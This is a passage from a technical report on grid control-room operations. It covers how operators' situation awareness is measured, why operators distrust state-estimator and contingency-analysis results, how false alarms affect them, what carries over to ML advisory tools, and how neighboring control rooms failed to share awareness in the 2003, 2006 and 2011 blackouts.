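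The groups did not differ significantly in overall performance. With seven people split between two groups, only a very large effect would have been significant, and the researchers also blame a lack of training with the tools. However, the ratings correlated strongly with one another. Operators rated higher for recognizing the state of the network were also rated higher for finding cues, building an accurate account of events and choosing good actions. Greitzer and colleagues see this as considerable support for their model of how operators decide. The correlations could also arise if a rater who was impressed by an operator gave that person high marks for everything. The researchers recommend better preparation for raters and more objective measures.

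Observer ratings can work when researchers develop them carefully. Green and colleagues report some evidence that ratings on one scale for infantry platoon leaders correlate with scores on objective questions and predict performance. They warn that a version for another job would need its own task analysis and might not share those properties.

### Watching the eyes and the brain

An eye tracker can be used without questioning the operator or stopping the work. The usual measures are the number of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), the time spent looking at an area, and the path the gaze takes. A trainer might check whether a transmission operator looked at line 1's loading after line 3 tripped, and score how many seconds passed before the first look.

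Fixations are hard to interpret. In the pilot by Gooris and colleagues described earlier, the three participants made about 38 fixations on a generator's set-point controls and about 12 on its limits. Dividing the viewing times by these counts gives an average of 0.44 seconds per fixation on the controls and 0.30 seconds on the limits. Gooris and colleagues explain that many fixations may indicate inefficient searching, long ones may indicate that information is hard to extract, and more time on an area may reflect its importance. Participants looked at the controls more often than the limits, and for longer each time, which is compatible with all three explanations.

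The pilot compared its eye data with a cognitive task analysis of what participants said while they worked. The analysis identified 16 kinds of object, 26 actions and 15 mental models. Generators and their output were among the things participants mentioned most, which agrees with the eye data and confirms that generators mattered in the exercise. The agreement does not validate eye tracking as a measure of awareness, because someone may remember a limit after reading it once or look at it without taking it in, and nobody stopped the simulation to ask whether participants knew the limits.

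Larger studies are more encouraging. Green and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that eye and heart measures can help assess awareness, but they want more research before recommending them. SRI's *Cognitive Performance of Control Room Operators* (2022) outlines a project to combine eye tracking, skin conductance and scores based on experts' judgments. The plan was to validate these measures first on students trained as operators and then on working grid operators. The organization that runs California's grid was one of the project's partners.

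Brain signals might eventually track awareness continuously. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, had participants perform several computer tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and also monitor automation that did the work for them. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 29 participants and blood oxygen in the brain from 24; 18 people had both recordings. They froze the tasks to measure awareness with SAGAT.

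An EEG index of engagement predicted the SAGAT scores even after the researchers allowed for workload, task difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen did not correlate with awareness. EEG also distinguished active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy, but three of the four conditions involved active work. If each condition supplied the same amount of data, a program that always guessed "active" would be right 75% of the time. The link with SAGAT is the more interesting result, but it comes from a laboratory task and would need testing on operators who talk, turn their heads and walk around.

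Any of these recordings may count as health data, so a utility has to decide who can see them and for what purpose. Operators who suspect their employer might use a recording against them will probably refuse to take part, or take part but behave unnaturally.

### Scoring the displays that operators open

A simulator can also log the sequence of displays an operator opens after an event. Fallon describes a plan to compare this sequence with the best one for the event, using two scores. Content accuracy reflects whether the operator opened the right displays, and order accuracy reflects whether the operator opened them in the right order.

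Suppose experts agree that after the Seattle–Renton trip an operator should open six displays in this order: the alarm summary, the network diagram, the substation page, the corridor flows, the contingency list and the generation display. The operator opens seven: the alarm summary, a weather map, the network diagram, the contingency list, the substation page, an event log and the generation display. Five of the seven are on the experts' list. The weather map and the event log are extra, and the corridor flows are missing.

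Content accuracy is the number of expected displays opened, divided by that number plus the extra and missing displays. Here it is 5 ÷ (5 + 2 + 1), or 0.625. For order accuracy, the researchers find the longest series of displays that appears in the same order in both sequences, ignoring any others in between, and divide its length by the number of displays the sequences share. The operator opened the contingency list before the substation page instead of after it. Leaving out either one gives a series of four, so order accuracy is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

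Both scores can be misleading. An operator who opens all six expected displays and two extra ones scores 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, for content. One who opens five expected displays and nothing else scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, even if the missing display is the contingency list. The formula can therefore rate a thorough operator below one who has overlooked the next danger. For order accuracy, an operator who opens only one expected display automatically scores 1 ÷ 1, or 1.0. A utility should list the missing displays by name beside the two scores, and mark in advance those that nobody should skip.

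The best sequence is also open to debate. Two experienced operators may reach the same correct conclusion by different routes, especially if one of them reads the flows from the wallboard, which the log does not record. Fallon presented the scores as a planned addition to the training, so their relation to awareness or performance is still unknown. The scores measure how operators gather information, and someone can open a display without taking in what it shows. But logging does not interrupt operators, and the same records can help designers find displays that operators consistently ignore.

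### Does awareness explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness should be treated as a separate concept, because explanations that use it can be circular. If an investigator's only evidence that an operator lost situation awareness is that the operator missed an overload, then "lost awareness" is just another label for the error and does not explain it. Reports on blackouts are open to this criticism whenever they cite inadequate awareness without independent evidence of what the operators knew.

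Endsley, who works for SA Technologies, answered her critics in several 2015 articles, including *Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded*. Her measurement work supplies the strongest reply to the charge of circularity. A trainer who uses SAGAT asks operators what they know before anyone can see how the scenario ends. The meta-analyses found that the answers predict who will do well later, so awareness cannot be just another word for the result.

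In Endsley's theory, good situation awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may understand the corridor perfectly and still choose the wrong generator, or misunderstand it and choose the right one by luck. This is plausible, but no single case can refute the theory, so the evidence has to come from groups. Correlations across a group can mislead, because experienced operators may both know more about the network and perform better for other reasons. A stronger test would change only one display and measure whether understanding and performance improve together.

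The reply therefore holds when someone has measured awareness, but it gives much less support to the phrase "loss of situation awareness" in an accident report, because nobody questioned the operators until after the accident.

PNNL's researchers raised a different objection, about the standard used to judge awareness. In its interviews about the August 2003 blackout, PNNL found that operators and reliability coordinators treated some readings outside the traditional limits as normal because such readings were common. Researchers who call these conditions abnormal judge the operators against a fixed standard set afterwards. PNNL argues for judging awareness against conditions as they were developing at the time. *A Sensemaking Perspective on Situation Awareness in Power Grid Operations* likewise proposes asking why the situation made sense to the people in it.

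Suppose a voltage is slightly below its traditional limit, as it has been on most afternoons that summer. A trainer freezes the simulation and asks whether the voltage is normal. The operator says yes, which is marked wrong. The operator knew the voltage but had grown used to it, so a score of zero would wrongly suggest inattention, and making the numbers on the display more prominent would not help. The trainer should ask for the voltage first and then whether it is normal, so that the score distinguishes an operator who missed the reading from one who has come to accept a low voltage as normal.

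### Finding out whether an advisory's user still follows the network

A utility should measure situation awareness with SAGAT, using questions mostly about understanding and projection. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Festa and colleagues found that SAGAT scores during monitoring were about half of those during active work. An ML advisory leaves the action to the operator, so the loss of awareness should usually be smaller than under full automation, but an operator who spends the shift approving recommendations is doing something close to monitoring.

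The other measures can easily miss the change. Performance stays good as long as the advice is right. SART scores may rise because the work feels easier, and a trainer may rate highly an operator who fluently repeats the advisory's explanation. With SPAM, the operator can read the answer off the screen. SAGAT blanks the advisory along with everything else, so operators have to answer from what they know.

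Even SAGAT can miss a loss of awareness if its questions follow the advisory too closely. In a hypothetical example, half the questions concern facts that the advisory displays, and half concern other parts of the network that matter for the same decisions. Without the advisory, operators get 75% of each half right. With it, they get 90% of the first half and 50% of the second. The overall score falls only from 75% to 70%, even though awareness of the parts of the network outside the advisory has dropped by a third. A utility should therefore report the two halves separately.

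The same operators should take the test with and without the tool, in matched scenarios long enough for attention to drift. The test should not penalize them for forgetting figures that a reliable program tracks for them, but it should check that they know enough to reject bad advice and to take over if the tool stops. In the Seattle–Renton corridor, they would need to know that line 3 is out, that the corridor has no spare capacity, and which failure would be worst.

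A utility cannot pause a live control room to test operators' situation awareness, but it can check the display logs for changes worth investigating. Suppose operators opened the contingency list after nine out of ten line trips before the advisory was introduced, but after only four out of ten a few months later. They may have stopped checking, or the advisory may show them the same results on its own screen. To find out which, a trainer can pause a simulated line trip after the advisory appears, blank the screens and ask the operators what would happen if another line failed.

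## Dealing with distrust of state estimation and contingency analysis

Operators have worked for decades with the state estimator and real-time contingency analysis (RTCA), two programs that compute things nobody can observe. Both programs inform operators but leave the action to them, so they are the closest precedent for an ML advisory. Operators sometimes distrust these programs, often with good reason.

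### How the answers go wrong

In the 1960s, engineers tried feeding substation measurements straight into a power-flow program. It would not solve, because real measurements always contradict one another a little. The state estimator instead looks for the voltages that fit all the readings best, by minimizing

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value it should have if the network's voltages were x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. The residual is the difference between a reading and its estimated value.

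Suppose three equally good readings of the flow on one line are 300, 304 and 380 megawatts. The best fit is their average, 328, which leaves residuals of −28, −24 and +52. The largest residual points to the third reading. Without it, the estimate is 302 and the residuals shrink to 2 megawatts. With only the first and third readings, the estimate would be 340 with residuals of 40 each way, so engineers would know that one instrument was wrong but not which. With only the third, the estimate would be 380 with a residual of zero, because there would be no other reading to check it against.

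A wrong switch status usually makes several measurements disagree with the estimate. If the model shows an open breaker as closed, the estimator calculates a flow on a dead line, and the mismatches appear all around that substation. But if the line would have carried little power anyway, the residuals stay small and the operator sees nothing odd. When RTCA then simulates the loss of another line, it routes some of the power over the dead line and may miss an overload.

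Readings can also freeze, and a frozen flow looks just like a steady one. PJM (2022), a reliability coordinator in the eastern United States, presented a case in which a model error affected both programs and some data had stopped updating. The organization involved added alerts for analog readings, such as flows, that do not update for 15 minutes and digital readings, such as breaker positions, that do not update for an hour. If RTCA runs every five minutes, about three runs could use a frozen flow before the alert.

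Sometimes the state estimator produces no solution. It adjusts its voltage estimates repeatedly, and if the inputs conflict badly enough, the adjustments never settle, which is called a failure to converge. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes several organizations whose estimators failed because a neighbor had changed its network and they had not updated their model of it. The neighbor's readings arrived marked as good quality but no longer matched the old model. The operator in such a case sees a convergence alarm and no bad data to explain it. The last successful solution may stay on the screen, so the display should show how old it is.

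Support staff got the estimators running again by deleting data points, freezing the neighbor's data at the last good solution, or giving its readings less weight. The new solution may be based on old or sparse data about the neighbor, and staff should tell the operator this.

Neither residuals nor convergence alarms will reveal that a contingency study leaves out an automatic protection scheme. Residuals compare the estimate with measurements of the present network, whereas a contingency study predicts the effects of outages that haven't happened. The blackout of September 8, 2011, in Arizona, Southern California and northwestern Mexico shows how much such a scheme can matter. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC (2012) found that a remedial action scheme meant to protect one transformer disconnected a 230-kilovolt line and more than 400 megawatts of generation while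 that transformer was at 38% of its normal rating. In their simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only the line, one utility would have lost power instead of the whole region. A contingency study without the scheme would have shown both the line and the generators still connected.

### The result that nobody opened

The blackout began when a single 500-kilovolt line from Arizona toward San Diego tripped. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers had lost power. The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade.

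Forty-four minutes before the trip, real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) at the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in southeastern California, had calculated that if one of the district's two Coachella Valley transformers failed, the other would reach about 139% of its normal rating. Its relays would disconnect it at 127%. The operator never saw the result. The program changed a color on a page that operators had to call up and did not keep open, but it made no sound and opened no window.

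When the 500-kilovolt line tripped, some of its power shifted onto the district's network and loaded both transformers to 130%. Three seconds later, the transformers' meters had gone past the top of their scale, so operators lost accurate readings of the overload. The relays disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds of the line tripping.

The district's RTCA could not have studied the loss of the 500-kilovolt line properly, because its model ended one or two substations beyond the district's borders. Acting on the transformer result would probably have helped anyway. Each transformer was carrying about 125 megavolt-amperes, against a normal rating of 150 and an emergency rating of 165. If loadings scale in proportion, the district would have had to cut the load on each to about 99 to keep one within its emergency rating after the other failed. The loss of the 500-kilovolt line added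 about 70 to each, which would then have brought them to about 169, or 113% of the normal rating. They would still have been overloaded, but below the point where the relays act, so operators would have had some time to respond. Real flows do not scale exactly in proportion, but FERC and NERC also concluded that early action might have saved both transformers.

A louder alarm might not have led the district to act sooner. RTCA had shown a similar overload on several days that summer, and the district's practice was to wait until the first transformer failed and then start more generation. FERC and NERC found no indication that the district would have changed this practice if its operator had seen the result. The district has since required operators to keep the RTCA display open, and it began work with a vendor on an audible alarm. These changes make the result easier to notice, but operators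 also need a rule for when to act on it before anything fails.

Two other organizations had no working RTCA. Arizona Public Service had a state estimator and RTCA, but neither was operational. Its operators relied on a manual of contingencies that engineers had studied in advance, and the manual did not cover the loss of the line together with that day's generator outages. The Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office lost RTCA more than half an hour before the blackout because its state estimator stopped solving, as a coordinator's had on the day of the 2003 blackout. The office did not tell its coordinator or its neighbors that it had lost RTCA.

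No operator in these cases looked at a result and disbelieved it. The 2011 blackout is strong evidence that a correct result can go unused, but weak evidence about distrust.

### Why operators set results aside

Interviews after the blackout give better evidence of distrust. Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013), in *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, interviewed operating and engineering staff at organizations in western North America. They found that operators sometimes did not rely on the estimator and RTCA because they believed the results gave no useful guidance. Some knew of errors in the network model, especially poor modeling of remedial action schemes. Others pointed to missing data from neighboring networks or to a wrong network layout, which arose partly because some switches do not report their position.

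These are real faults of the kinds described above, so much of the distrust was probably well founded. The coordinator for the western grid had such a fault in its RTCA model in 2011. The model gave the Coachella Valley transformers half the impedance (opposition to current) that the planning model did, which changed their calculated loading by about 16%. For a true loading of 120%, an error of that size could produce a calculated loading of 101%, which looks like a marginal overload, or 139%, which is far past the point where the relays act.

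However, Whitely and colleagues recorded staff's beliefs about the tools and did not compare those beliefs with how often the results were right. The interviews are also more than a decade old, and some models have surely improved since. A utility that wants to know whether its own operators are too skeptical has to check the results for accuracy. It can recompute each result that indicated a need for action, using corrected data, and look up in the logs what the operator did.

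| What the records show | Likely explanation | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The result was wrong and the operator set it aside for a good reason | Justified distrust | The data or the model |
| The result was right, and the operator saw it but did not believe it | Disuse of a sound tool | Feedback on how often the tool is right |
| The result was right and nobody opened the display | Poor alerting, or too much other work | The display, the alarm or the staffing |
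| The result was right and the operator believed it, but procedure allowed waiting | A weak operating rule | The procedure |

Training operators to trust the tool would be harmful in the case in the first row and useless in the cases in the last two. The case in the third row needs closer attention when it arises during an emergency. In 2011, the operator at the coordinator's study desk, whose job included monitoring expected conditions after a contingency, had to leave those duties to answer telephone calls and help a colleague.

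Distrust is useful only if the operator has something else to turn to. FERC, NERC and the regional bodies examined this in a joint review that included discussions with nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators. The review found them prepared for limited failures because they had redundant systems and data (FERC, 2021). If the main tools failed for more than two hours, which is rare, they would need other data sources and kinds of analysis. Discussions cannot show how well a crew would carry out such a plan at night.

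In *Real-time Assessments*, Calhoun and Thiry (2021) use the review to frame questions for a control room: how can staff tell a data fault from a model fault, and when should operators stop relying on the estimator and start an alternative assessment? They give 10 or 15 minutes as example time limits. A fixed limit is sensible because operators then don't have to keep debating whether the next run might work.

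One organization handled such a failure well. It lost both the estimator and RTCA when its two sets of communication servers supplied contradictory data. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) reports that the organization asked its coordinator to monitor contingencies and made its own assessments with a simpler program based on outage distribution factors.

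Crews get little practice at dealing with failures of state estimation or contingency analysis. NERC analyzed 521 failures of EMS functions that organizations reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. Spread over some 200 transmission operators and reliability coordinators, that is about one each every two years. The count presumably omits most brief failures, which are much more common. Crews may therefore be used to an estimator that recovers by itself, and may wait too long when it doesn't.

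### When most alerts are wrong

A tool can be good at finding problems and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose it catches 95% of real problems and errs on 2% of sound cases, and one case in 1,000 has a real problem. These are its results for 100,000 cases:

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alert | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

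Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, about 4.5%, are right. An operator who dismisses any one alert will probably be correct, but dismissing them all would mean missing 95 real problems. A vendor could truthfully call this tool 98% accurate, since it is right in 97,997 cases, but a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

Better detection would barely raise the share of alerts that are right, which would be 4.8% even if the tool caught all 100 problems. Cutting the error rate on sound cases from 2% to 0.1% would instead raise the share to 49%. A utility comparing advisory tools should therefore ask how many false alerts each would produce in a normal week on its own network.

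The share of alerts that are true also depends on conditions. If a storm raises the rate of real problems to one case in 20, 71% of the same tool's alerts are true. Operators who learned on quiet days to ignore it would then ignore mostly true alerts. On a quiet day, an RTCA run of 9,000 cases with these error rates would produce about 180 false alerts and 9 true ones every five minutes.

These rates are invented, and RTCA's real errors are less random than the example assumes. A wrong rating in the model produces the same false overload on every run until somebody corrects it. Operators can learn to discount that entry and still use the rest of the list. Discounting it is reasonable for a few days, but the longer the rating stays wrong, the more likely it is that a real overload will appear on the same line and look like the false one.

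### What false alarms and misses do to operators

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when a tool raises an alert, from reliance, assuming all is well when it raises none. False alarms should weaken compliance, and missed problems should weaken reliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested this with 32 students, who did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a simulated system. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

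This suggests that control room operators who are tired of false overloads may also stop believing an empty contingency list and spend time checking the network by hand, even if the tool almost never misses a real problem. In the example above, that time would be wasted, because only 5 of the 97,907 cases without an alert had a real problem.

Professionals may cope better with false alerts than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analyzed 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers that aircraft were coming too close together. About 45% were false. Centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

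That is reassuring, though the controllers worked in easier conditions than grid operators do. More than half of the alerts were true, and controllers could see for themselves when aircraft were converging. Grid operators can check only the simplest contingencies in their heads, so they are much less likely to recognize a true alert among false ones. We can't assume either result holds for RTCA until researchers have varied its false alerts and misses in a simulator with grid operators.

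### Repairing the tool and showing its condition

Operators need to know which results to doubt and when. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), a guide to complying with its standards, lists signs of trouble that software can monitor. For the estimator, these include abnormal readings, the time since the last solution, and mismatches between the power entering and leaving a point on the network. For RTCA, they include the running time and the number of contingencies it could not solve. The guide advises using several signs together. RTCA can finish on time with many contingencies unsolved, and a display of running time alone would not show this.

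The guide also suggests combining the signs into one index, with a mild warning when the index is more than two standard deviations from normal and a severe one beyond three. If the index follows a bell curve and the programs run every five minutes, chance alone would push it past the two-deviation mark on the bad side six or seven times a day, and past the three-deviation mark once every two or three days. A quality warning can therefore become a nuisance alarm. NERC recommends reviewing the index periodically to reduce false positives, and a utility could also require two bad runs in a row before issuing a warning.

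NERC's standards require organizations to indicate the quality of their data to operators, but not the quality of the analysis, because support staff sometimes monitor that instead. This arrangement is weak at night, when those staff may be at home. Operators should at least see whether the last run solved, how old it is and which area is doubtful. A single green or red light can't show which area is doubtful, and an operator who doesn't know that has to distrust the results for the whole network.

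Software can check some telemetry without an estimator by comparing the flows measured at the two ends of a line, which should be close. A sudden disagreement suggests a failed instrument or communication link. One that persists for weeks, even after a technician has tested the instruments, more likely comes from an error in the model. Chen, Sarma and colleagues (2010) describe how engineers at ERCOT in Texas use the estimator's results to look for such errors.

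Keeping the model correct is slower work, and much of it depends on other people. Neighbors have to announce a new substation early enough for everyone to add it to their models. It also helps if they use the same equipment names, since different software may shorten the same name differently. The organization in PJM's case now tests model changes on a separate copy of its system before using them. EPRI Journal (2016) describes engineers "data-chasing" to find out whether two tools disagree because of the model, the assumptions or the calculation method. EPRI proposes storing one master model for all of a utility's tools. That should reduce contradictions, though an error in it would reach every tool.

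Feedback may reduce disuse the most, because it gives operators a reason to change their minds. Whitely and colleagues recommend measuring whether RTCA correctly identified contingencies that later occurred, and how accurate its analysis of them was. Suppose RTCA predicted that losing line 3 between Seattle and Renton would load line 1 to 72%, and the measured loading after line 3 tripped was 70%. Operators who see both numbers within minutes get evidence of RTCA's accuracy that a training course could not give them. Trips are too rare to provide many comparisons, but crews often take lines out for maintenance, and each planned outage offers another test as long as conditions have not changed much since the prediction.

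NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) recommends that the state estimator automatically save the cases it could not solve. Operators should have a troubleshooting guide and refresher training that reviews recent failures. An operator who reports a strange result should also hear what caused it.

### What an ML tool can borrow

Most of these measures can also be applied to an ML advisory tool, with software that checks the age and consistency of its inputs, saves each case and compares its predictions with what happened. A utility that buys the tool from a supplier still needs these checks. NERC holds an organization responsible for the quality of any outside estimator or RTCA results it uses, and says that the supplier must provide enough data to judge them. A utility's contract for an ML tool should also require the supplier to provide enough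 data to judge its results.

An organization should also write operating guidelines before an ML tool arrives. When Whitely and colleagues asked about synchrophasors, which take precisely timed measurements many times a second, people widely recognized their value. But operators lacked the training and experience to use the new tools with confidence, and organizations had not fully settled what to do when the tools detected a problem. An accurate ML tool could go unused for the same reasons.

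Convergence is harder to reproduce in an ML model. When a state estimator's inputs conflict badly enough, it produces no solution, which warns operators that something is wrong. A typical ML model returns an answer for any input in the right format, including a network layout unlike anything in its training data. It may attach a confidence score, but that score comes from the same training and can be high when the answer is wrong. Residuals can be calculated only where a measurement exists to compare with the model's output, as when a demand forecast is checked against actual demand an hour later. For a recommended switching action, the nearest substitute is the power-flow check described earlier, which misses errors in the data it shares with the model.

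When an engineer corrects a transformer's impedance, the false overload it caused disappears for a reason the engineer can explain to the operator. Retraining an ML model on a case it got wrong may correct that case but also change its answers to others. The utility would have to rerun its saved cases after every update and tell operators what had changed. Otherwise, their experience with the old version could mislead them about the new one.

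A utility can imitate non-convergence in an ML tool by using ordinary software to withhold the tool's advice whenever the estimator has not solved, an important reading is stale, or the present combination of outages is too different from those in the training data. The limit on that difference is difficult to set, and a strict one would withhold advice most often in storms, when operators most want it. Before buying the tool, a utility should test the rule on records of its worst past storms and count the hours in which advice would still have been available.

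## Keeping neighboring control rooms aware of the same events

Operators need to know about some events in their neighbors' networks, including changes that could stop their own state estimator from solving. Endsley defines shared situation awareness as the degree to which people who work together have the same understanding of what they both need to know.

Neighboring control rooms can stay aware of the same events without having identical knowledge. Two neighboring transmission operators both need to know how much power flows on the line between them, how much it can carry at each end, and whether either of them is about to switch it. Neither needs the other's messages about faulty sensors, and a utility that copied all its alarms to its neighbors would flood them with alarms too. The shared understanding also has to be correct, since both crews can hold the same mistaken view.

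Endsley's account of team awareness has four elements. Requirements are the facts, interpretations and predictions that both parties need. Devices, such as telephones and common displays, carry information between them. Mechanisms are mainly shared mental models, which let two people draw the same conclusion from a number without discussing it. Processes are working habits, such as questioning a colleague's assumptions or agreeing on what to do if a plan fails. Devices are the easiest to buy, but control rooms with good data links can still lack the other three elements.

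### What passes between organizations

*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 report on the 2003 blackout, describes how North American organizations exchanged information at the time.

| Channel | What it carried | How current it was |
|---|---|---|
| Data links between control centers | Flows, voltages, generation and frequency | Updated every 2 to 4 seconds |
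| Shared outage database | Lines and generators out of service, plus 48-hour forecasts of demand and reserves | Updated immediately by some organizations, once a day by others |
| Electronic tags | Size, timing and contract path of each power transfer between areas | One tag for each transfer |
| Telephone | Anything, including plans and doubts | Whenever somebody called |

There was no deadline for reporting outages to the database. If a line tripped at 14:02 and its owner updated the database once a day, a neighbor without a direct data link could keep modeling the line as in service until the next day.

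Some control rooms also had fuller data links than others, and software was often incompatible between rooms. Guttromson and colleagues found very few tools that helped operators share an interpretation of events. One was an e-mail system in western North America for posting important events, actions and observations.

Most of that exchange took place by telephone. The PNNL team went through 619 pages of transcripts from the day of the 2003 blackout, with more than 400 speakers from over 50 organizations, and analyzed nine typical conversations in detail. Some exchanges were about the physical state of the network, such as whether a line had tripped. Others were about operational status, the researchers' term for what operators were considering, had decided and expected to happen. A data link can show that a line carries 900 megawatts, but not that the neighbor plans to cut the flow in ten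 minutes. The researchers therefore expect operators to keep calling each other even if every control room gets complete data.

Nearly a third of the exchanges were greetings or attempts to find out who was on the line. The team chose the nine conversations as typical of frequent activities, so that share is only a rough guide to the day's calls. Still, direct lines between desks and a display of the caller's name and role would be cheap ways to shorten calls.

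### August 14, 2003, minute by minute

On the day of the blackout, FirstEnergy ran the network in northern Ohio. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighboring network, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator. The table is based on the task force's account.

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew | What others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
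| 14:02 | A line trips in Dayton Power and Light's area | The trip had no significant effect on their network | MISO's state estimator does not work properly, partly because of this trip |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails | Nothing | FirstEnergy's computer staff do not know either |
| 14:20 | Some of FirstEnergy's remote consoles start to fail | Nothing until 14:36, when a technician at one site telephones | A pager alerts the computer staff |
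| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and recloses | Nothing, because they get no alarm or log entry | AEP has an indication of the trip |
| 14:32 | AEP telephones FirstEnergy about the line | AEP's report, which their own alarms do not confirm | AEP knows that the line tripped |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails | Nothing | A pager alerts the computer staff |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Nothing, though screens may take up to 59 seconds to refresh | A pager alerts the computer staff again |
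| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Nothing | MISO and AEP still receive accurate data from FirstEnergy |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server | Nothing, and nobody asks them whether alarms are arriving | The computer staff believe that everything works again |
| 16:04 | MISO fully identifies the danger to FirstEnergy's network | Callers have been reporting trouble that conflicts with their view of the network | MISO now has a usable analysis |

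For more than an hour, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room understood that the computers were failing. Most of the EMS still collected valid data, so the operators could have found the tripped lines by opening the right displays. They saw no reason to look, because they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. When callers contradicted this, the operators relied on their outdated information and discounted what they heard.

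AEP's call at 14:32 was a good chance to discover the failure. Either AEP's indication was wrong or FirstEnergy's alarms were, and FirstEnergy had received no valid alarm for 18 minutes. The FirstEnergy desk in the 2016–17 count averaged 786 alarms a day, or about 10 every 18 minutes. Alarms cluster, and the rate in 2003 may have been different, but 18 minutes without a valid alarm justified a check. The control room also had paper charts of the load and of flows on two important lines. The pens drew flat lines once both servers had failed, and there is no sign that any operator noticed or reported it.

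FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the operators, who needed that information most. They did not recognize it as a shared requirement. The processes were also weak, because the operators didn't use a conflicting report to check their own system, and the computer staff didn't ask them whether the restart had restored the alarms. The telephone and data links worked, so the devices were not the main weakness.

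Even if FirstEnergy's operators had believed every caller, they would have known only which lines had tripped. Investigators later simulated the network as it was after 15:05, with a large generator also out of service, and found that some further single failures would overload lines beyond their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy did not run such a study that day and did not routinely do so. MISO had the data but no working analysis until 16:04. The organizations could tell each other by telephone what had happened, but none of them could project what the next failure would do.

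A control room can guard against a silent failure with a separate program that checks whether the alarm software is still processing events and warns the operators if it stops. FirstEnergy had no such program. The warning should also go to the reliability coordinator and neighboring control rooms, who would then know to report trips by telephone instead of assuming that the affected control room had seen them. Whenever a caller describes an event that the local screens don't show, the operator should check when the last alarm arrived, open the display for the substation involved and ask the caller to read out the measurements. This check takes a minute or two, but supervisors will have to insist on it because most such calls will probably have a harmless explanation.

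### One line with two limits

Three years later, operators in northern Germany misunderstood each other despite exchanging plenty of information. UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, investigated what happened in its *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. A shipyard had asked E.ON Netz, a German transmission operator, to switch off a double line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. E.ON Netz, its German neighbor RWE and the Dutch operator TenneT prepared for an outage at 01:00 on November 5.

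Around noon on November 3, the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed but did not tell RWE and TenneT until 19:00 on November 4, 31 hours later. The forecast it sent to all UCTE members in the meantime did not include the outage. The operators had reduced the scheduled power trade for the original time, but when the shipyard asked for the change, auction rules already prevented them from doing the same for the new time. Prompt notice would not have changed that, but it would have given RWE and TenneT a day to study the new plan and perhaps object.

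All three organizations then agreed to go ahead. RWE and TenneT had found that their own networks would be secure, but E.ON Netz's staff assumed theirs would be too, without doing the calculation. In fact, with the double line out, E.ON Netz's network and some of its lines to neighbors could not withstand a single further failure.

The line between E.ON Netz's Landesbergen substation and RWE's Wehrendorf substation had different relay settings at each end. The relays at Landesbergen would disconnect it at 3,000 amperes, but those at Wehrendorf would do so at 2,100. When the current reached RWE's warning level of 1,795 amperes, E.ON Netz's operators would have seen a margin of 1,205 amperes, while RWE's saw 305.

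E.ON Netz said its operators did not know the Wehrendorf settings. RWE said it had sent them in 2003 as part of a routine exchange, and UCTE records that RWE mentioned them again by telephone that evening, about 20 minutes before the line tripped. The settings had therefore reached E.ON Netz, but its operators did not use them to judge how urgent the situation was. Both control rooms should have had the lower limit on their displays, next to the line's current.

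At 22:08, RWE called to demand urgent action. Two minutes later, E.ON Netz connected two busbars (the conductors that join lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen. Its operators expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but they had not calculated the effect and, in their hurry, did not consult RWE. Later simulations showed that it instead increased the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped at once, other lines followed, and the continental network split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

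E.ON Netz could have changed the output of power stations during the half hour before RWE's call, but saw no immediate need. After 22:07, doing so would have taken too long. If E.ON Netz and RWE had shared the same understanding of the limit, they might therefore have prevented the split, though UCTE did not test that in a simulation.

UCTE recommended joint training, exchange of security studies and planned remedies, and a platform showing every operator the state of the whole network in real time. The platform would have helped most after the split, when operators with only a partial view of the network failed several times to reconnect its three parts. It would have helped less before the split, unless it also showed protection settings and planned switching.

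### Coordinated action in Spain and France

Europe now has such a platform, the ENTSO-E Awareness System, named after the association that succeeded UCTE. Operators used it, along with direct calls and e-mail, during the blackout of April 28, 2025, in Spain and Portugal, according to *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (Power Peak Digest, 2025), a trade-press summary of the investigators' first report.

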